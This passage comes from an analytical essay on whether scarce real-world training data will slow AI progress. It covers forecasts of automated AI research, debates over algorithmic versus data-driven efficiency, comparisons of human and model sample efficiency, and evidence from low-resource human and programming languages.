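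To find out, Davidson proposes that a company develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics, and then test it on very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or an old government computer system. The company would also test it on a few real-world jobs, and keep changing the algorithm until it transferred well. The digital tests would reveal an algorithm that was good only at mathematics, but they might miss one that depended on something they all had in common, so the real-world jobs are the important part of the test.

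The company might not need many jobs to test an algorithm. If the algorithm learned 20 jobs picked at random and succeeded at every one, the company could be 95 per cent confident that it would succeed at at least about 86 per cent of all jobs. In practice, companies would tend to pick jobs with willing employers and quick results, and success at those would be weaker evidence about the rest. Reed's objection that developers need varied real problems to choose a good algorithm therefore has some merit, but a varied sample of jobs is much less than he thinks AI systems will need to learn the jobs.

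Other sceptics doubt that a small sample will be enough. The news site Transformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who suspects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert trajectories in every field. Sceptics also see a circular problem with synthetic data, because models can't simulate messy real-world settings well enough until they have data from those settings. A very efficient learner could solve this problem with a few real examples, but no experiment on today's models can show whether AI systems will invent such a learner.

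### A thousand people for four months

If such a learner existed, Davidson thinks companies could collect the data for each job quickly. In his scenario, 1,000 workers per job would record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That would supply about 330 person-years of work, which he rounds to 300.

This is as much experience as about 110 three-year apprenticeships, so an AI system could learn 100 times less efficiently than an apprentice and still have enough. But Davidson estimates that today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. The comparison is loose, since it sets a lifetime of words against training for one job. Taken at face value, it implies that sample efficiency would have to improve by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 before his recordings were enough.

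An emergency that each worker meets once in ten years would appear about 33 times in the recordings. But recordings made from June to September would miss the busy season of an accountant whose clients file their taxes in the spring. A few long recordings would be more useful than a thousand short ones for work whose mistakes take years to appear, such as building houses. The short recordings would show every stage of construction on one site or another, but might never follow a builder from a bad decision to the leak it caused two years later.

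A camera also misses what can't be seen, such as how the dough feels to a baker or what an engineer is thinking as she looks at a drawing. An apprentice can try things and be corrected, whereas a system that only watches has to work out what would have happened if the worker had acted differently. Davidson accepts that some skills are so specific to one position that an AI system would have to shadow the one person who has them, which would take longer.

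His estimate depends most on the whole world working together, and his greater uncertainty is whether organisations would share their data at all. For 3,000 jobs, companies would need three million volunteers at the same time. Paying each of them $5,000 would cost $15 billion, which is a lot but not impossible for an industry whose leading companies, according to Transformer, already spend billions a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing. Recruiting three million people and getting their employers to agree would probably be harder than paying them. The four months also cover only the recording, not preparing the recordings or testing what the system had learned from them.

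### How soon the explosion might begin

Davidson's essay is about what would follow the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, has tried to forecast when AI research will be automated. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a good deal. The term means roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI systems able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

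This was a large change from three months earlier, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. At the time, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It estimated that the company's combined score on many tests had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis,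 and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. This evidence is therefore relevant to how soon AI systems could do AI research, but hardly relevant to how quickly they would then learn nursing.

METR considered training data as a possible cause of the speed-up, along with computing power, hiring and algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's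 models improved faster because the company bought more expert data (which would support Reed's view), because its AI systems made better data (which would support Davidson's), or for some other reason.

Lifland and colleagues don't mention data shortages in their summary of their six forecasting methods. Most of the six extend recent trends, such as how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff. Past data shortages have slowed those trends, so the forecasts account for data limits as long as the limits don't get worse. Davidson's two delays are reasons to think the limits will get worse. One of the six methods is Davidson's simple model, which gives about a year to superintelligence if software alone can drive the explosion. If that model leaves out the two delays and the delays would double the time, superintelligence would arrive near the end of 2028 instead of 2027.

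Missing data is a bigger risk to the forecast for white-collar work than to the forecast for AI research, because AI companies own the records of AI research, while law firms, insurers and government offices own the records of most other office work. For both forecasts to come true in 2027, AI companies would have to collect those records within a few months or build systems that don't need them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's findings.

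Davidson is also more cautious than the AI Futures Project. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI systems were much better at AI research than he had realised, and that he now expected full automation sooner. He was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware, which he thought "still could go either way". The doubts he listed were about computing power. Even without acceleration, he expected automated research to make AI progress two to three times faster. In that case the efficient learner might take years to arrive, giving companies time to collect much of the missing data in the ordinary way.

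## How much data a new skill takes

Reed's and Davidson's guesses about how much recorded human work AI would need differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, mainly because they disagree about how much AI will be able to learn from a given amount of data. The cause of past progress is some evidence about who is right. Davidson can reasonably expect further gains if AI systems have been getting much better at learning from the same amount of data, but if they have improved mostly because developers gave them better data, as Reed believes, past progress is a poor guide to fields without such data.

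### Better algorithms or better data

Researchers usually measure gains in efficiency by how much less computing it takes each year to train a model to a given level, and many call these gains "algorithmic progress". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 test results to give each of 179 models a single capability score, C. It then assumes that C = k log F + b, where F is the number of arithmetic operations in training, k is how much a model gains from more computing, and b is the quality of everything else.

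The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within one family, such as Meta's LLaMA 2, because Meta trained the whole family with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This figure is very uncertain because there were only three suitable families. The first LLaMA family gave a factor of 5, LLaMA 2 gave 4 and LLaMA 3.1 gave 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50.

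Other estimates vary just as widely. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), lists three estimates between three- and fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, based on how little compute later models needed to match a level that others had already reached. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two- and fiftyfold.

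None of these numbers separates algorithms from data. Ho and colleagues count both as part of a recipe, so b rises when a developer filters its web pages more carefully or when someone invents a better network. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the improvement. Almost six years passed between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, and their designs don't look different enough to explain that.

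Epoch AI thinks the best argument for the importance of data comes from Millidge, one of the two researchers Reed cites, who made it in August 2025. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. Now they use heavily processed and often machine-made text aimed at the tasks they want their models to do, and the largest developers spend billions of dollars on it. Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Llama 2 but performs far better. He offered his argument as an informed opinion, not a measurement, and suggested testing it by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design, each once on 2022 data and once on 2025 data, with the same amount of computing each time.

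Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is a form of better data that can save a great deal of computing. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training computation. But some studies that tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so Epoch AI isn't sure that these kinds of data can account for it. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, lists recent improvements that are algorithmic, including a training method called Muon that is worth about a factor of two. The reply also finds a more than tenfold gain on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, without distillation or synthetic data. Some of that gain could still come from developers choosing better human-written text.

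Another explanation Epoch AI considers is that a few inventions help more as training runs grow. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers used before it. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 operations, the advantage would exceed 20,000-fold. Most of it would come from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. The extrapolation extends the results of small experiments by five orders of magnitude, so it is quite uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues also scored models on how well they predicted text, which would probably miss much of the benefit of data chosen to teach a particular skill.

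Newer figures from the companies don't settle the matter. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models, the average prediction error that pre-training lowers. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in ability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But that count covers only each model's own training run, not the computing Anthropic uses to make synthetic data. A model can look algorithmically efficient because an earlier model made good data for it.

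Much of the progress between 2023 and 2025 came from training done after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Almost all the gains in that period came from later training, including the RL that produced models able to reason at length.

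RL is hard to classify as either an algorithm or data. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), calls it a kind of synthetic data generation, because the developer uses a lot of compute to find attempts that pass a verifier, then trains the model on them. On this view, RL gives the model more data in fields where somebody can build a verifier, rather than making it learn more from less data.

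Pre-training has sped up again since then. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured how well 13 OpenAI models predicted code that the company had kept out of training. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times as fast. Larger models, better algorithms and better data would all lower the error, so outsiders can't tell which did. Radar Digital reports that improvement on tests of ability has not sped up as much.

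### Why the split matters for forecasts

If better algorithms produced all of the sixfold yearly gain, they would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 2.4 a year, the square root of six. This is because training computation is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of data, and efficient developers increase the two together. Davidson's recordings of 1,000 workers per job would be enough only if sample efficiency improved by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which would take about 8 to 10 years at this pace. If better data accounts for half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale), it would take 15 to 21 years. Davidson expects AI systems to do research much faster than people do now, so these are not forecasts for his scenario, but they indicate how much progress would have to come from the explosion or from a single large discovery.

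The average may also hide big differences between fields. Most of the better data that developers have bought and made is for programming, mathematics and office work. Ho and colleagues say their tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so there could be a sixfold gain on those tests and almost no gain in nursing.

Progress through better data might make an intelligence explosion more likely. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing for larger training runs could block an explosion, but that shortage may matter less for gains from data. Epoch AI suggests that AI systems could perhaps keep improving just by building better RL environments. So if Millidge is right, Davidson has more reason to expect fast progress in fields where a computer can supply the practice, and less reason to expect AI that can learn without that practice.

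Patel agrees with Millidge, but for a different reason. Freely available models trail the best private ones by only about four months. Anyone can train on a private model's answers, but they can't copy its training methods that way, so Patel infers that the answers are what matters. This is some evidence, but methods spread too, because DeepSeek and other developers publish detailed training reports and researchers change jobs.

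### A child's words and a model's tokens

People show how little data a learner can need. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million words by adulthood. The best models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. For the largest training sets that developers have disclosed, of 36 to 40 trillion tokens, the ratio is 180,000 to 200,000. (A token is slightly shorter than a word, but that hardly matters here.)

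Patel also uses the learner driver who needs 20 hours of practice. He says that even with the driver's sixteen years of earlier experience, the total is at least three to four orders of magnitude less than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Whether this is true depends on the company. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its software in control and a person supervising. At 30 miles an hour, that is some 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times as much. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, which at the same speed is only about 70 times as much, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Most of the argument about sample efficiency is over whether to count the driver's childhood, and leaving it out raises both ratios more than 4,000-fold.

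### Whether a larger model would close the gap

Patel uses a formula from DeepMind to argue that size alone wouldn't make a model learn as efficiently as a person, although larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, and Patel guesses that the best models have about 5 trillion parameters.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models and found that their loss roughly followed

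loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too little data. People in the field call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model in the same paper. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

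When a model has the lowest loss possible for its computing budget, a small trade between parameters and data leaves the loss unchanged. The budget is proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer could use 1 per cent more parameters by giving up 1 per cent of the data. The extra parameters would lower the second term by *a* per cent of its value, and the lost data would raise the third term by *b* per cent of its value. These two amounts must be equal, so the second term is *b*/*a*, or 0.82, times as large as the third.

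If the model were infinitely large, the second term would disappear, and the third could grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss returned to its original level. Since the third term is proportional to 1/D^b, the model could reach the same loss with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten.

The original constants contain a mistake. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published formula fitted it badly. Their corrected values, about 0.348 for a and 0.366 for b, give a 7.1-fold saving. Both this saving and the original one are far below 50,000. An infinitely large model that read only a child's 200 million words would do about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.4 to 1.7 billion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on well over 100 times that many in 2020. A model 20 times larger, the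 ratio between Patel's figures for the brain and the best models, would give only a four- or fivefold saving.

The amount of data a larger model would save depends on the size and training data of the model it is compared with, more than Patel allows. Developers often train small models on far more data than the best balance of size and data requires, because small models are cheap to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, infinite size would cut the data needed for the same performance by a factor of about 55 with the original constants, or 165 with the corrected ones. This may explain part of the gap in driving, because the model has to run on a computer that fits in the car. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most, which is some 3,000 times fewer than the number of connections in the brain.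 For a model with Patel's 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, though, infinite size would cut the data by a factor of only three to eight.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, so applying it to an infinitely large model is a very long extrapolation. It also describes one way of training, in which the model reads fresh text roughly once. A better learning method could have different constants or follow another formula. So the calculation rules out closing the gap with size alone, but it leaves open the possibility that someone will invent a better learning method, as Davidson hopes.

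Another problem is that the formula compares models with equal loss. Language models already predict the next word better than people do, so no child reaches the loss used in the calculation. After 200 million words, a child can hold a conversation, learn a trade and notice when something is wrong. Nobody knows how many tokens a model would need for those abilities alone, without the facts and writing styles it also learns. The formula also doesn't cover how many examples a trained model needs to learn one more skill, which is the number that matters in a field with little data.

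### What people know before they start

The best objection to these comparisons is that they set an experienced person against an untrained network. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much prior experience helps people play a simple video game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and collects a key. They made versions with the same rules but different pictures. In one, plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects. In others, the ladders blended into the background, things that worked alike looked different, or gravity pulled sideways. People finished the original game in under two minutes. When the researchers hid most of the clues about objects at once, people took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random.

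An RL program with no earlier experience, tested on a smaller version of the game, did about as well when the objects were made unrecognizable, because it had never learned what things like ladders were for. People therefore learned the ordinary game quickly mostly because of what they already knew. A fairer comparison is between a person and a model that has finished its general training, and that gap looks much smaller. Current models can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its manual once.

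Some would also count evolution as part of the person's training data. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of the best models take up terabytes. The genome is actually about 0.75 gigabytes, since each of its three billion letters carries only two bits. Evolution could still have supplied a good learning method and useful drives such as curiosity, which take far less space than knowledge.

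The 200 million words also leave out what a child sees and feels, which is a larger omission. If each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, a twelve-year-old has taken in roughly 15 times as much information by sight as the largest published text collections contain. But Patel and Byrnes both point out that people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else, so sight can't be what makes people efficient learners. Blind children do still touch things, move around and find out what happens when they act, which a model trained on text never does.

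Patel's strongest evidence comes from models that have already had their general training. Data companies such as Mercor and Surge advertise for specialists in work as narrow as turning old files into polished Word documents. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and marking schemes and explain their reasoning, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. In reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do it once or twice.

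This comparison is fairer because both learners start with a broad education, and it fits Reed's view that skills have to be taught one at a time. But it is based on how much data companies buy, which may be more than a model needs to become competent. A company that sells a model to millions of people profits from raising its reliability from 95 to 99 per cent, and those last few points may take most of the examples. A more informative test would give a trained model and a trained person a task that is new to both, and count the examples each needs to reach the same standard.

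### Getting more from each example

Developers have had little reason to use text sparingly while it was plentiful, so there may be easy ways to use less. Training on the same text up to about four times already works well. Yang and colleagues (2025) paired related documents in a collection, trained a model to write one document in a pair from the other, and added its output to the training data. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters then gained up to about 60 per cent of what they would have gained from 20 times as much real text.

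Lee and colleagues (2026) started training a model on grid patterns instead of language. A hidden rule produced each pattern, and the model had to work out the rule to predict what came next. After 160 million tokens of this, the model learned ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Starting with ten times as much web text helped less. The patterns contained no facts about the world, so the model presumably learned a general skill at finding rules. This is encouraging for Davidson because this synthetic data needs no real examples, but a gain of 1.6 times is small compared with the 1,000 he needs.

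Programs that learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it have reduced the data needed by much more. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play. It planned by predicting what its moves would lead to. Its median score was 1.29 times the human score. For comparison, AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league in the strategy game StarCraft II, used about 18 years of recorded human games and some 13,300 years of play against itself.

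Scores varied widely around the median, however. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games but did very badly in some of the others. In Private Eye, a detective game where points are rare, it scored about 100, while people scored about 70,000. It did best in games that reward quick reactions and worst in those where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. Baking bread gives some feedback every morning, but in a lot of work in data-sparse fields, feedback is rare, as it is in Private Eye.

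A program can also build its model of the world from recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,500 hours of people playing the game Minecraft to train Dreamer 4, which learned to simulate the game and then practised in its own simulation. It then found diamonds in the real game, which takes thousands of steps, though it had never played the real game in training. It did better than earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. Only about 100 of the hours needed a record of the players' key presses as well as video. That is promising for learning trades from head cameras, but Minecraft has fixed rules, and the camera shows everything that happens in it. For nursing, a company would have to build a simulation of patients, and it lacks the records it would need to do that.

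Most of these methods save data by using more compute for each real example. This is worthwhile in a field with little data as long as compute is plentiful, but during an intelligence explosion it would be scarce.

### If the experience were equal

Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, argues that no existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from 30 hours of lessons in a real car, even if it first spent the equivalent of 18 years wandering through virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. He includes those 18 years because he accepts that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with everything Waymo has done. If an algorithm could learn this way, he argues, a company would have used it by now, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

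Even if the resulting model were too big for a car, a company could show that the method worked by running the model in a data centre and letting it drive a simulated car. Model size therefore seems a weak answer, and Byrnes also rejects it. His argument allows that prior experience may explain much of the gap, but suggests that a missing method also contributes. Reed and Davidson could both accept that, but they would disagree about whether automated researchers can find the method without first practising in the outside world.

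Byrnes also objects to leaving imagined practice out of the count. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself, and he thinks that number is relevant to how it learns, even if a later program could play most of them "in its head". While a person goes over a game in their head, they aren't taking in anything new. But he agrees that imagined practice is useful to someone with plenty of computing power and very little data. A company trying to automate a field with little data is in that position, so for this purpose only the real examples need to be counted.

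A model can be worth training even if it learns less efficiently than a person. Patel notes that a human who had to read all the public code on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth teaching. A developer can train a model that way because it pays for the training once and then sells the skill in billions of sessions. This works for common tasks that are much the same everywhere, such as a large part of bookkeeping. A job that only a few hundred people do, or one that changes before the practice material is ready, doesn't offer that return, so the cost of each extra example may determine whether anyone automates it.

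## Whether skill carries over to fields with few records

The number of examples a company must buy to teach its model a job depends partly on what the model already knows from other work. If skill at programming, law and geometry makes a model a fairly good land surveyor, a few hundred examples of surveying may be enough to teach it the rest. If nothing carries over, the company has to teach surveying from the beginning, and do the same for every other job with few records.

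Comparing languages is a good way to test whether skill carries over to fields with few records. Translating a sentence is much the same task in German as in Fijian, but models are trained on far more German. Programming languages are even better for this, because researchers can set identical problems in each one and a computer can mark the answers.

### One grammar book

Kalamang is a Papuan language that linguists documented only recently, and language models have seen practically none of it in training. In 2024 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a dictionary, some translated sentences and parts of a 500-page Kalamang grammar, and asked them to translate. The best score into Kalamang was 45.8 on chrF, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters it shares with a correct one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar at once, later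 scored 59.1, according to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025). That was higher than the score of the human used for comparison, who was not fluent in Kalamang.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, checked which parts of the book had helped a model that seemed to have learned a language by studying it. They separated the example sentences and word pairs with English translations, which made up less than a fifth of the text, from the grammatical explanations, which made up the rest. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, and scored its translations on a version of the scale that also takes word order into account.

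| Material in the model's input | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English. For translating into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but Aycock and colleagues could account for the scores by counting how many of the test's words appeared in the input. Tidying the example sentences and adding word-by-word glosses closed most of the gap. A small translation model trained on the sentences for an hour scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang. Adding the explanations made Gemini's translations worse for Guarani, which appears a little in models' training data.

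Gemini had relied mainly on the grammar's translated examples. Some 80,000 words of commentary on Kalamang added almost nothing to the 18,000 words of examples, which supports Reed's distinction between commentary on a game and the record of one. But 18,000 words is very little, about what a person hears or reads in nine hours by Dwarkesh Patel's estimate. A model with no earlier exposure to the language still learned a good deal from those examples, presumably because it had already picked up how languages work in general.

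The translations were still poor. *Speaking of Language*, a 2026 overview of this research, rates scores between 25 and 55 for translation into English as "almost usable". Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model, and a newer one may be better at applying a rule it has read. Even the old model could use grammatical information to help pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. Adding a list of Kalamang's grammatical features, such as its word order, to the examples raised accuracy on this task by up to 3 percentage points.

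### Learning to use a dictionary

Developers can train a model to make better use of such material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) worked with two small models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and eleven languages or dialects with few records. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and, where possible, passages from a grammar. They trained one copy of each model with reinforcement learning, using the chrF score as the reward, and another with supervised fine-tuning on correct translations. They then tested the copies on five languages from other families, including Kalamang, that were not used in this training.

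On dialects from the training set, the fine-tuned copy of the larger model scored 60 and the RL copy 52. On the five new languages, the RL copy averaged 27, the original model 18 and the fine-tuned copy 9. Fine-tuning had taught the model particular languages but made it worse at using a dictionary in four of the five new ones.

The skill that carried over from RL was using reference material, and it was of little use without any. When Šnajdr and colleagues took away the dictionary, sentences and grammar, the RL copy's score for translating into Kalamang fell from 35 to 17. In separate training runs, leaving out the dictionary lowered the score by 8 points and leaving out the sentences lowered it by 7. Leaving out the grammar lowered it by less than 2, much as Aycock and colleagues would have predicted.

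The comparison matters in practice because companies that buy expert trajectories use them for supervised fine-tuning. If large models behave like these small ones, demonstrations of one job will help little with the next, and RL will help more. But it is very uncertain whether they do. Patel guesses that the best models have more than a thousand times as many parameters, and they go through many kinds of training, which may keep them from fitting any one kind so narrowly.

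### Languages with little text on the web

The newest models do much better in languages that have at least some text online. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models on round-trip translation, in which a model translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. It used the same English sentences for all 29 languages. Three small models compared the two English versions and scored how much of the meaning survived, and the researchers converted these scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The scores agreed well with those of professional human annotators.

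Languages with more web text generally scored higher. The correlation between a language's average score and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, was 0.86. German scored 0.88 and Fijian, with a share about 60,000 times smaller, scored 0.29. Between these two languages, each tenfold increase in text corresponded to an average gain of about 0.12.

But the gap is closing. Between the oldest and newest models in the comparison, the average score for the languages with the least data rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The average for well-documented languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve. If a tenfold increase in text raises a language's score by about 0.12, a language would need roughly 30 times as much text to gain the same 0.18 without a newer model.

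People probably didn't put 30 times as much Fijian on the web in those few years. Either models have become better at applying what they learn from other languages, or developers have found text that Common Crawl doesn't contain. There is some evidence for each.

Results for Maltese suggest that extra text matters. Maltese has one of the smallest shares of Common Crawl in the test, but its average score is about 0.74. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to carefully translated documents and public investment, since Maltese is an official language of the European Union. They also note that some developers leave certain small languages out of their training data while others deliberately invest in them. Large differences between models also suggest that extra text or effort matters. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), a similar test, gave Google's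 Gemini 3 Flash 75.4 out of 100 on African and South American languages and the next best model 43.7. Other leading models came close to Gemini in some better-documented languages, so general ability does not seem to carry over by itself. Google probably had more text in the African and South American languages or made a special effort with them.

Models translate better when they reason before answering, which is the evidence for better carry-over. In the *M-GATE* test, reasoning first helped in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average. The model had no new text to learn from, so it must have been making better use of what it already knew. But the effect is smaller than the rise of 0.18, and the average covers all the languages, including the well-documented ones.

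Round-trip scores may also overstate the models' skill. A model could write odd Fijian and still translate it back into the right English, and no Fijian speaker checks the Fijian. In a separate test, linguists in each language wrote sentences that depended on rules English doesn't have and kept the ones that models got wrong. The median model did no better than chance at telling the correct sentences from the faulty ones. The models the linguists rechecked did far better on ordinary errors that had not been picked for difficulty. Essentially all models also failed the hard Japanese and Polish sentences, so a shortage of text can't be the only reason for this weakness.

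### Rarely used programming languages

New programming languages show how models perform when they have had almost nothing to learn from. For *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated 227 hard programming problems into nine languages. Two of them, Gleam and MoonBit, had their first stable releases in 2024. In mid-2025, the website GitHub had 21.5 million public projects in Python but only 2,900 in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit. The researchers tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini.

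The models solved 59 to 89 per cent of the problems in Python and Java but at most 1 per cent in Gleam and MoonBit. They solved 27 to 84 per cent in five languages that had between 22,000 and 981,000 projects. So the models could work in a language with a small fraction of Python's data, but not in one with almost none. Further training on the few projects available raised the scores in Gleam and MoonBit to about 15 per cent. Giagnorio and colleagues then restored the models' ability to follow instructions, which raised the scores above 25 per cent.

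These models are also old, and they had to write each program in one attempt, without running it. A human programmer would read the error message and try again. In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, Li and Krishnamachari (2026) let GPT-5 do the same in Idris, a language with about 2,300 public projects and an unusually strict compiler (the program that checks code and makes it runnable). GPT-5 solved 22 of 56 Idris exercises on its first attempt, compared with 45 of 50 in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang, a moderately popular language. It solved 34 of the Idris exercises when it could consult the language's manual, and 54 when it could see compiler errors and the results of failed tests and revise each program up to 20 times.

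On the hardest exercises, most of GPT-5's revisions were attempts to get the program to compile. Once the program ran, it usually needed few further corrections. GPT-5 could mostly solve the problems but lacked the Idris to express the solutions, and the compiler's feedback provided enough information about the language to make up for the missing examples. The comparison with Python isn't quite even, since GPT-5 had only one attempt there.

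Programming languages designed to be strange make a harder test. Brainfuck programs are written with eight symbols, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count in Whitespace, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 standard problems in five such languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python. Sharma and Chopra chose languages with no commercial value because AI companies have no reason to buy training data for them.

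OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved at most 2.5 per cent of the problems in any of the five languages when the prompt included the language's documentation. Adding three worked examples hardly helped. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then let GPT-5.4 work on four of the languages as a programmer would, with files, a command line and unlimited use of an interpreter to run its programs. It could submit three answers to each problem.

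| Language | Public projects | Documentation only | Up to five rounds of feedback | Full set of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The same model went from almost total failure to almost total success, though examples were just as scarce. The number of public projects also stopped mattering. Brainfuck has by far the most public projects, but several of the six models in the later study scored lowest in it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every problem in Whitespace but only 15 per cent in Brainfuck.

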